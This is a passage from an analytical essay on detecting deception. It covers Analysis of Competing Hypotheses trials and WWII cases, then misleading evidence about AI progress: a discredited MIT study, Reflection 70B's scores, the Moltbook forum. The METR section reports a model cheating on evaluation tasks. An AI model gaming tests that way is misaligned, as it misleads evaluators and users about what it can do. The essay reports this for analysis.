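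Suppose, using invented probabilities, that he starts with a 70% belief in a landing at A, 20% in a landing at B without deception and 10% in a landing at B with deception. The agents would report an army facing A 90% of the time if the landing were at A or if there were deception, and 10% of the time if the landing were at B without deception. Their reports then raise his belief in A to 85%. But A remains seven times as likely as deception, just as it was before the reports, so further reports of this kind could never raise his belief in A above 87.5%.

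The photographs do separate the two. If he would see so few landing craft only 10% of the time before a landing at A, but 60% of the time if the enemy were deceiving him, the odds fall from 7 to 1 to 7 to 6. His belief in A falls to 47%. (The second figure is only 60% because the enemy might have put out dummy craft.)

Evidence of a deception is often the absence of something that should be visible. Heuer advised analysts to work out what they would expect to see if the enemy had a given plan, how likely they would be to see it, and what to conclude if they don't. The second step is easy to skip. If aircraft would find an invasion fleet nine times in ten, failing to find one is strong evidence that it isn't there. If cloud and enemy fighters mean that they would find it only two times in ten, they would miss a fleet that was there 80% of the time, so failing to find one should hardly change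 the analyst's mind.

The controlled agent in the last row provides the most direct evidence of deception, because the enemy would seldom use him to give away a real target. This evidence is also the hardest to get. An enemy who realised that the defender knew about the agent could also have him name the real target as a bluff.

Nothing in the table counts against deception, which is a weakness of the method. Heuer himself pointed out that almost any evidence can be made to fit the idea that someone is deceiving you. An analyst who chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it will therefore favour deception if that hypothesis is vague. He can reduce the problem by making the hypothesis specific, for example by writing that the army facing A does not exist and that the enemy has gathered his landing craft opposite B. A clear sighting of troops boarding real ships opposite A would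 then count heavily against it.

### Does ACH work?

The best-known test of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) asked participants to judge what caused the explosion on the USS Iowa. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues first described it in a technical report, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), and Lehner and others published it in a journal in 2008. The 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They received 60 pieces of evidence by email in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points between three possible causes. Half of the participants used ACH.

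Cheikes and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a hypothesis and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. A correlation of zero would mean no bias. Overall, the correlation was 0.28 with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and 0.36 without it, not a significant difference. Among people without analytical experience, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

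The apparent benefit of ACH for inexperienced people comes from comparing seven who used it with five who did not. The significance test treated the nine observations from each person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Those who used ACH also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end. The researchers found no sign that this timing mattered, but they checked only the experienced analysts, who had not benefited from ACH.

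Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, reported in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. Half of the analysts received a half-day of training in ACH before the test. All 50 then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

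Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda (36%), compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have produced 25%. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better.

The training did change how the analysts worked. Of those who used ACH, 80% considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with 32% of the others. But only 12% of the ACH group took account of the size of the tribes, compared with 52% of the others. ACH has no step for this, although the sizes matter for the same reason that a defender's starting belief matters in the landing example. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH also reached a final conclusion that did not match their own tables.

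Part of the problem may be that analysts don't follow the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as taught. Only five of the 25 followed their training and ignored the supporting evidence when choosing a tribe. Dhami and colleagues mention another study in which US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also found that a British defence intelligence manual contains a different scoring rule under the same name. Analysts who count supporting evidence are not necessarily making a mistake, because it can be informative too.

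Other tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been no more encouraging. Folker (1999) found that ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Whitesmith (2019) used an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti writer was either a gang member or a street artist. Some of the evidence came from informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. They checked whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another and with the evidence, and found that ACH gave no advantage.

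*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial by Maegherman and others in which 191 law students investigated a suspect who seemed guilty. The students asked more questions that might clear him than questions that might incriminate him, whether or not they had learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), so there may have been little bias for the method to correct. Only about a third of those who had learned ACH said they had used its table.

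On this evidence, ACH has little or no overall benefit and may make some judgements worse. An intelligence service shouldn't treat a completed ACH table as protection against deception.

None of these trials tested the situation in which a target most needs help. In the tribal problem, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could trust what he said, and the instructions listed all four hypotheses. The trial therefore could not show whether ACH prompts analysts to consider deception when they would otherwise overlook it. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a simple problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is reasonable for the scoring, but adding a column for deception is a separate step that nobody has properly tested. An analyst can add the column and ask which reports distinguish deception from the obvious explanation without adding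 up the scores.

### Other ways to improve judgement

Telling people about a bias doesn't usually remove it. Heuer cites an experiment in which people saw their own errors and were urged to correct them, but still made the same kind of error on new questions. Practice with feedback may work better. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and let them practise avoiding it. The improvement lasted at least two months. In an older experiment, people became less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence when they imagined how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way.

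A target can test a report that confirms his views by asking how he would have judged it if it had said the opposite, which takes a minute or two. A German officer reading Garbo's report that Normandy was a diversion could have asked whether he would have demanded more proof if the same agent, with the same sources, had reported that Normandy was the main attack. If so, he was accepting the actual report too easily. However, the two experiments that tested this exercise did not involve an opponent who was choosing the evidence.

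Statistical methods have produced larger gains. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) took the answers to the tribal problem, adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, and then combined the estimates of several analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. Combining estimates works because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. It would do much less against a successful deception, because the analysts would all be wrong in the same direction.

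### Checking the source and its independence

Before weighing a suspicious report, an analyst can ask whether the opponent had a motive to plant it, an opportunity to deliver it and the means to make it convincing. This quick, simple check would have raised doubts about Curveball, who wanted asylum, had German intelligence officers ready to listen, and knew enough chemical engineering to sound credible.

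The check can show that deception was possible, but not that it happened. In wartime an opponent nearly always has a motive, so the answers tend to confirm whatever the analyst already suspects. Israeli intelligence mistook Sadat's visit to Jerusalem for a trick, and these questions would not have corrected the error, because Egypt had an obvious motive and had deceived Israel four years earlier. The question about opportunity is the most useful, because the analyst can often investigate it by tracing how the report reached him. The support for these questions comes from past cases, and the trials of ACH did not test them.

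Independent channels offer better protection, since a deceiver has to control or fool each of them. But they are expensive, and a new network of agents may take years to build. A target usually discovers too late that he needs one. The protection disappears if the channels share a hidden origin, as Garbo and Brutus did.

People are bad at allowing for duplicate evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) tended to treat two pieces of evidence as independent even though one always matched the other. They did so even more when the researchers made the duplication more obvious. If one deceiver controls several agents, a table with a separate row for each agent may therefore lead an analyst to count the same deception several times. The analyst would do better to group the reports by origin before scoring them.

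A deceiver can also pass false information through a channel that belongs to the target. German pilots took their own photographs of the Firth of Forth and of the dummy landing craft in Libya, but the British had let them fly there. To judge whether a channel is independent, the analyst has to know who owns it and who decides what it can observe.

### Writing down assumptions and tests

Writing down an assumption makes it easier to question. Listing assumptions takes a few hours and some willingness to look foolish, and it often fails because people don't notice the ones they most need to list. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at producing a full set of hypotheses even when they try.

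A target needs to check its assumptions as well as list them. Before the 1973 war, Israeli officers could clearly state the Concept, their assumptions about when Egypt and Syria would attack, but they missed that Sadat had chosen a smaller war to which it did not apply. A more useful list would have included what each assumption depended on and who would check whether that was still true.

The British trial provides a small test of this idea. Fifteen of the 25 analysts who used ACH checked whether their conclusions would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one of the 25 who did not use it. The ACH group was hardly more accurate as a result. But the problem was invented and came with perfect information, so the analysts' assumptions were unlikely to mislead them and checking those assumptions could do little to improve accuracy.

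An analyst can also state in advance what evidence would change his mind, which guards against explaining away each sign as it arrives. If the Israeli officers on duty the night before the Hamas attack had agreed a month earlier that any three warning signs on one night would trigger an alert, they would have had to argue against their own rule to justify not raising one.

If such a rule is badly chosen, it regularly produces false alarms. An opponent who learns of it can avoid the signs, or display them repeatedly until the target abandons the rule. Hamas's plan to call up its elite force again and again would have had that effect. Analysts may also choose signs that do little to test their conclusions. In the British trial, 18 of the 25 analysts who used ACH listed future signs to watch for, 68 in all. Only 19 would have counted against their conclusions, while 22 would have supported them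 and 27 could have done either.

Heuer suggested that analysts should sometimes set aside their earlier judgements and think the problem through from the beginning. He admitted that no experiment had shown that people can do this, or that it works. A colleague who has not seen the earlier judgements could do it more easily, but the office would then need two analysts for work that one could do.

### A separate counterdeception staff

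Some questions are too large for one analyst to make the best case both for and against deception. Heuer's example was whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its missiles during arms control negotiations. The evidence was highly technical and had accumulated for years. He suggested a separate staff to make sure that someone examined the possibility of deception properly.

American intelligence had counterintelligence officers who checked the agents it recruited, but William Harris had pointed out that it had no equivalent among its analysts. Heuer hoped a counterdeception staff could fill this gap, and he called the idea a kind of insurance. He argued mainly from the comparison with counterintelligence, described his proposals as suggestions, and offered no evidence that such a staff would detect more deceptions.

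The staff would need money and skilled people. Officers whose job is to find deception will tend to find it, for the same reason that people who watch for an attack overestimate its likelihood. The long dispute over the defector Yuri Nosenko shows how hard it can be to end such a suspicion. Colleagues will also learn to ignore the staff if they know it always argues for deception. Heuer saw this danger and wrote that the staff should be neither an elite nor a permanent devil's advocate, meaning someone assigned to argue the other side.

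Recruiting people who really disagree might help. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person groups of students, all using a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that genuine disagreement may provide some of the benefit expected from a devil's advocate.

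In the report by Daniel and colleagues, Theodore Sarbin proposed choosing people for "acumen", meaning skill in seeing a situation as the opponent sees it. These people would judge whether the suspect information formed a logical and believable plot. But a competent deceiver also tries to produce a believable plot. Genuine intelligence is often untidy, and a staff trained to look for a good story might have rejected the real German plans captured in 1940, as the Belgians did.

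### Preparing to be wrong

A target who can't detect a deception can still limit the damage by preparing for more than one possibility. Daniel and colleagues note that careful commanders seldom stake everything on one belief, which is why deceptions rarely mislead their targets completely. In 1944, most German generals expected the main landing at Calais, but they still kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

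Preparing for more than one possible attack protects a target without depending on anyone's judgement of the evidence, but it can spread forces too thinly. A commander who guards every beach is weak on all of them, and a deceiver who creates ambiguity is trying to make him do this. A central reserve is usually better, because the commander can wait to send it until he knows where the attack is. This works only if the reserve can move in time and he is willing to send it, and the Germans had trouble with both in June 1944.

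## What follows for people with strong views about AI progress?

Investors, officials and researchers must make decisions about artificial intelligence without knowing how fast it will improve. Some expect rapid progress, while others expect progress to stall or think companies have exaggerated most of it. Few people on either side can examine the leading systems closely, so they rely on papers, demonstrations, social media posts and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

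Unreliable papers, scores and posts have circulated widely since 2024. The people behind them included a student, the head of a start-up, a man making a joke and sellers of AI apps. None is known to have studied an audience's beliefs as closely as the British studied Hitler's, so these cases are better evidence of what people will accept than of how a skilled deceiver would exploit it.

### A study of AI in a materials laboratory

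In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool that a large American company had supposedly given to 1,018 scientists. The scientists specified the properties they wanted in a new material, and the tool suggested recipes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations. The paper also claimed that most of the benefit went to scientists who were already the most successful, and it included a survey suggesting that the scientists were broadly unhappy with the tool.

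The BS Detector, a newsletter that later examined the case, quotes two eminent MIT economists praising the work. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". *Nature*, *The Atlantic* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it.

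The paper began to lose credibility after Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 to question its academic integrity. Dugan and Lahart describe his doubts in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a *Wall Street Journal* feature from November 2025. Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and he couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies later told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or given Toner-Rodgers any data.

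Other evidence counted against him. A United Nations agency found that he had apparently registered the domain corningresearch.com, which could have made emails or web pages look as if they came from Corning. An early draft of the paper divided the scientists into 421 teams, and a draft five months later had 221. If both drafts covered 1,018 scientists, the average team had grown from 2.4 people to 4.6.

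On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research. It did not say that Toner-Rodgers had invented them, and it kept the outcome of its internal review confidential. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real, but that he had forged the agreement to use them after the company tried to withdraw. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the whole study. Fabrication is the most likely explanation, since the only two companies anyone has suggested were involved both deny it, but no public ruling has established it.

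The paper suited people who expected AI to speed up science, but it contradicted the views of both economists who praised it. Acemoglu doubted that AI would make workers much more productive, and Autor thought it could help less skilled workers catch up. Magruder's principle, applied to their opinions about AI, would not have predicted their enthusiasm. Dugan and Lahart point instead to a department that took its students' honesty for granted and to a shortage of data about AI at work. The most important preconception may have been about the paper's source. The mixed findings may also have helped, because readers tend to expect a forger to tell a simpler story.

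MIT published its statement 131 days after Elkan's email. The economists had started investigating in January, but other readers could see only the praise. On 5 March, Toner-Rodgers presented the study again at a materials science workshop.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a model that was supposed to check its answers for mistakes before giving them. He said he had made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and called the result "the world's top open-source model". That claim would have appealed to anyone who believed that a small team with one good idea could overtake the large laboratories.

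Outsiders could download the model, so they were able to challenge the claim within days. The Decoder (2024) reported on 10 September that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had found the model worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload that had mixed several models. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted that the scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far", as VentureBeat reported.

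Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published an explanation, which VentureBeat (2024) describes. He had found a bug in the code that scored the model. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the score fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. On GSM8K, which contains easier problems, it fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Of the other four scores, two fell and two rose slightly. Chaudhary apologised for launching without proper testing and released the training data and code.

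Users had also accused the two men of passing questions to Anthropic's model Claude, because the online version of Reflection sometimes called itself Claude. Chaudhary confirmed that he could reproduce some of this behaviour but denied using Claude. One critic replied that Chaudhary could have spent the month training a new model to behave the same way. That is possible, but the critic had turned evidence offered in Chaudhary's defence into further evidence against him, which shows how a suspicion of deception can be stretched to fit contrary evidence.

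The original scores were wrong, but people still dispute whether anyone meant to deceive. A bug could have inflated the scores, and enthusiasm could explain why nobody checked them before the launch. On the first day, a reader would have struggled to tell an honest mistake from fraud.

### Two misreadings of one Apple paper

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, used puzzles of increasing difficulty to compare standard models with "reasoning" models, which write out their working before answering. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest.

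People who already doubted the technology took this as confirmation. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Zvi quotes a post with 12 million views claiming that Apple had "proved" that such models don't reason at all. The paper didn't show this, and its result for medium puzzles is hard to reconcile with the claim. Zvi thought the research seemed fine if described accurately.

A reply dated 10 June, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), suited the opposite view because it attributed the failures to the test. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had produced it as a joke with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal".

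One of its main arguments concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so Lawsen argued that the models ran out of room to write the answer. His revised figures undermine this argument. At ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, the 511 moves needed for nine disks take about 5,100 tokens, or 8% of a 64,000-token limit, yet he reports that most models failed before reaching nine disks. In the revised version, Lawsen concedes the point and argues that the models chose to stop early.

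The reply also correctly pointed out that the Apple researchers had included unsolvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three, and had counted the models' answers to them as failures. This error affected only one of the four puzzles, so it couldn't explain the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he admitted running too few trials for a firm result. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a similar argument seriously. Someone who read the joke was therefore right to conclude that Apple's test had faults, but mistaken to think that a researcher had carefully refuted the paper.

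Lawsen soon explained that he had been joking. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying that a researcher had told him of regularly having to review conference papers of about the same quality. But a 20 November post by a machine-learning journal club in Austin, Texas, still treated the reply as real research by Anthropic staff. Shin (2025), who wrote the post, corrected it six days later after hearing from someone at Anthropic. He said the satire had worked because it expressed concerns that many researchers had about the Apple paper.

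### Posts by humans on a forum for machines

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) could post. Within days, some of the agents seemed to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and started inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of "the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would escape human control. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, was nearly as impressed.

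*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts running the forum's supposed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone with access to the exposed database could post as any agent. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher investigated the three most popular screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* also traced viral posts to humans.

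Li tried to estimate how much of the activity was human. The agents' software normally woke them on a schedule, every four hours or more, so regular posting suggested that an agent was working alone. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posted every four hours, give or take an hour, would score about 0.25. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. On this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

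The 15.3% is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and decides at random whether to post, with probability p each time. Its expected score is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though no human is involved. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. The upper threshold is more reliable, because such an agent's expected score never exceeds 1.0, but a faulty server could still cause an irregular schedule. The method also covered only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of nearly 56,000.

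Li's other check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log in again. Irregular agents came back first, which shows that their owners were paying attention but not who wrote the earlier posts.

Agents can write this sort of thing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that his own agent produced similar comments when he asked it to, and that comments appeared too quickly for humans to have written them all. Moltbook mixed real machine output, jokes, prompting and marketing. People who expected AI systems to develop their own plans had little reason to ask who had started a particular conversation. Some people also stood to make money from the excitement, since the price of a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%.

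### What each side would accept too easily

The table lists beliefs a deceiver could exploit. Some of the false evidence resembles the cases above, and the rest is hypothetical. Several of the beliefs may be partly true, which would make them more useful to a deceiver.

| Existing belief | False evidence that would pass easily | Who could gain | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rapid progress:** each new model is a large advance | An inflated benchmark score | A company seeking investors | Outsiders test the model on unpublished problems |
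| **Rapid progress:** AI is already transforming research | A study with large gains and secret data | The author, or a company selling the tool | The employer denies that the study took place |
| **Rapid progress:** AI systems are forming their own goals | Screenshots of agents plotting | Marketers and cryptocurrency holders | Server logs show that a human wrote the post |
| **Stall or hype:** models can't really reason | A test with unsolvable or wrongly marked problems | A competitor, or an author seeking attention | Someone proves that a problem has no solution |
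| **Stall or hype:** companies stage their best results | A forged leak saying that humans wrote the answers | A competitor, or an investor betting on a fall in the share price | The model does equally well on an outsider's computers |
| **Stall or hype:** progress has stopped | A weak public model, while the company keeps a better one private | A company hoping to avoid regulation | Independent testers examine the private model |
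| **Rival country:** it is far behind | Stories about chip shortages and failed projects | A rival government that wants less competition or fewer trade restrictions | Its released models do well, or its data centres use far more power than the stories allow |
| **Rival country:** it is about to overtake | A staged demonstration or altered scores | The rival, for prestige, or domestic companies seeking money and looser rules | Outsiders can't reproduce the results |
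| **Rival country:** it can only copy | A model that gives a foreign competitor's name as its own | A rival hiding original work, or domestic companies seeking protection | A useful method appears there first |

False claims that a system is powerful are easier to refute than false claims that it is weak. Anyone with access can give a supposedly excellent model a hard problem and watch it fail. When a supposedly weak model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the tester may have prompted it badly or the developer may have held back a better version. A deceiver can reinforce the belief that progress has stopped largely by publishing nothing, since people easily overlook missing evidence.

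Companies that need investors have the opposite incentive, so false evidence of success is probably more common. It is also more likely to be discovered. Testers found problems with Reflection 70B in less than a week because they could download it. The materials study went unchallenged for six months because nobody outside could see the data. Secrecy seems to have protected it more than its fit with readers' opinions did, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

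### Beliefs about a rival's programme

Governments face the hardest version of the problem, because their rivals have a motive to deceive them and some control over what they can see. A government that believes its rival is far behind in AI is in a similar position to Israel in 1973, when Egyptian officials encouraged the Israelis' low opinion of Egypt's army. A country with a strong AI programme could do the same by letting its engineers complain publicly about old equipment, and some of the complaints could be true.

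It is easier to check whether a rival is about to pull ahead if the rival has released its model. If it has only shown a demonstration, the audience has to judge from what the rival chose to show. Officials may also have their own reasons to accept the claim. German intelligence officers apparently inflated their count of Allied divisions for such reasons, and an agency might exaggerate a foreign AI programme to protect its budget, so the false evidence could come from inside the country.

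American analysts mistakenly treated a lack of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding biological weapons. To avoid the same mistake, an official who suspects a secret AI project should decide in advance what signs of it could not be hidden. Training a very large model takes many chips and a great deal of electricity. If he finds neither in places where a search would probably have found them, he should consider the project less likely to exist. The test works less well for small projects and for improvements in software.

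People may keep the third belief, that a rival can only copy, after seeing evidence that ought to be neutral. If a foreign model calls itself by an American model's name, its developers may have trained it on the American model's answers. They may also have used public web pages that contain such answers, or used American competitors' services to produce only a small part of the training data. Reflection 70B called itself Claude, and two years later that still doesn't show what its makers did.

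### Honest results that allow several readings

A deceiver might not need to forge anything, because a real figure may already fit what the target believes. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a June 2026 post, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate is higher if cheating counts as success than if it counts as failure. METR called none of the three figures robust.

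The highest figure, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of working time and about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, which is less than a day and a half. Someone who expects AI progress to stall could quote the lowest figure, someone who expects rapid progress could quote the highest, and both would be citing a real measurement. A company or government that wanted to encourage either belief could quote only the figure that supports it, leaving out the other two and METR's warning.

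The three figures measure slightly different things. A buyer who needs work done properly should count cheating as failure. A safety researcher might care more about how capable the model was when it cheated, since finding a way round a test can take skill. Using one figure for a particular purpose doesn't make the others false, but readers learn very little from a figure quoted without its scoring rule.

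Published figures can also change for reasons that outsiders can't see. In September 2026 OpenAI posted its announcement of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it and posted it again. Fortune (2026) noticed that some of the evaluation results were better in the second version. OpenAI said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. There is no evidence that it meant to mislead anyone. Readers who distrust OpenAI could still see the change as manipulation, while admirers could see it as a routine correction. Publishing both sets of figures with the reason for each change would leave both groups less to guess about.

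### Do strong views distort judgement about AI?

The best-known evidence of a consistent error concerns people who expected too little AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert in its study is substantially underestimating progress. People would make this kind of mistake if they relied on older impressions of AI or gave too little weight to new evidence against their views.

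The finding is good evidence that cautious forecasts can be badly wrong, but only indirect evidence that this is why. The median expert, whose forecast falls in the middle of the group, may not hold a strong view. A sensible forecaster can also underestimate something that speeds up unexpectedly. And benchmark scores may rise faster than a system's usefulness in ordinary work.

Evidence about the other side is more anecdotal. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus complains that many people kept sharing Lawsen's joke as if it were real after its author had explained it. Marcus is a prominent critic of AI, so he had a reason to notice this mistake in particular. In the same post, he says nobody has written a convincing reply to his defence of the Apple paper, although about 90,000 people have read it. He may be right, but he is badly placed to judge replies to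 his own work.

No published experiment appears to have given the same false result to believers in rapid AI progress and to sceptics and measured how carefully each group checked it. Psychologists' studies of uneven scrutiny on other subjects, such as the death penalty, suggest that both groups would probably check unwelcome results harder, but can't show which group would do so more. Viral posts are poor evidence on this question, because a post can reach millions of people who disagree with it, and people who check it without commenting leave no public record.

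Strong views may also help people notice errors. Someone who thinks Apple's paper is wrong has a reason to check whether the boat puzzles have solutions, and many people learned from Lawsen's joke that some don't. A field may correct its mistakes faster when each side checks the other's work than when everybody agrees. This works only if people on both sides can see the data and are willing to repeat a correction that hurts their own case.

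### Has anyone reinforced a false belief on purpose?

No public record appears to show a government or a leading AI company planting false evidence to strengthen a mistaken belief about AI progress. Proving it would take something like the Hamas planning papers, a document that identifies the audience, describes its beliefs and proposes how to encourage them. A false or exaggerated claim is not enough, because its author may have believed it or only wanted attention.

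The marketing accounts behind two of the Moltbook screenshots come closest to this kind of deception. Their owners sold messaging apps for AI agents, so they stood to gain if people thought that agents wanted to talk in private. They also had an easy way to spread the story, but none of this proves that they chose it because they knew what their audience feared. If the materials study was fabricated, it was also a deliberate deception, but its author's purpose is unknown. He may have been more interested in getting a good job than in persuading anyone of something about AI.

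The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance. The British kept their use of double agents in the Second World War secret for more than twenty years, and the most widely used AI systems have existed for far less time. Companies also have confidential data and legal reasons to say little. But honest enthusiasm, careless testing and competition for attention already produce misleading evidence regularly, so the known cases can be explained without a secret campaign.

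### Checking the materials study

Three of the guards against deception can be tried on Toner-Rodgers's paper as it looked at the end of 2024.

Readers could have asked themselves whether they would have accepted the opposite result. Those who expected rapid progress might have realised that, if the paper had reported that the tool made scientists 44% less productive, they would have wanted to know which company it studied and how it measured new materials. The same questions applied to the actual result. This test would have done little to help Acemoglu and Autor, because the paper already contradicted their views and they believed it anyway.

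Tracing the evidence to its origin would have helped more. By the end of the year, a reader could point to *Nature*, *The Wall Street Journal*, testimony to Congress and two famous economists. All of them relied on one student's description of a dataset that nobody else had examined, so together they were a single piece of evidence.

The third guard is to write down fabrication as a hypothesis and look for evidence that separates it from the alternative. The detailed statistics couldn't do this, because a forger could have invented them, but the company's silence was more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader started with a 2% chance of fabrication. The reader also thought a company that had run the experiment would keep quiet about such a success one time in four, while one that hadn't would certainly say nothing. The silence would then raise the chance of fabrication to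 about 7.5%, which is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify an email.

If the reader then learned that Corning and 3M both denied taking part, and thought this would happen one time in ten if the study were real, the probability that it was fake would rise to 45%. The denials would count for less if a secretive company would both keep quiet and deny everything. A website registered to imitate Corning would be much stronger evidence. If the reader thought a forger was fifty times as likely as an honest student to register one, the probability would then rise to about 98%.

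Most readers in December 2024 could not have discovered the website, and Corning might not have answered a stranger's email. But readers could still have waited to rely on the paper until someone else had seen the data. An economist lecturing the next week would have had to give up a striking example, but waiting would have made almost no difference to an official planning a research budget.
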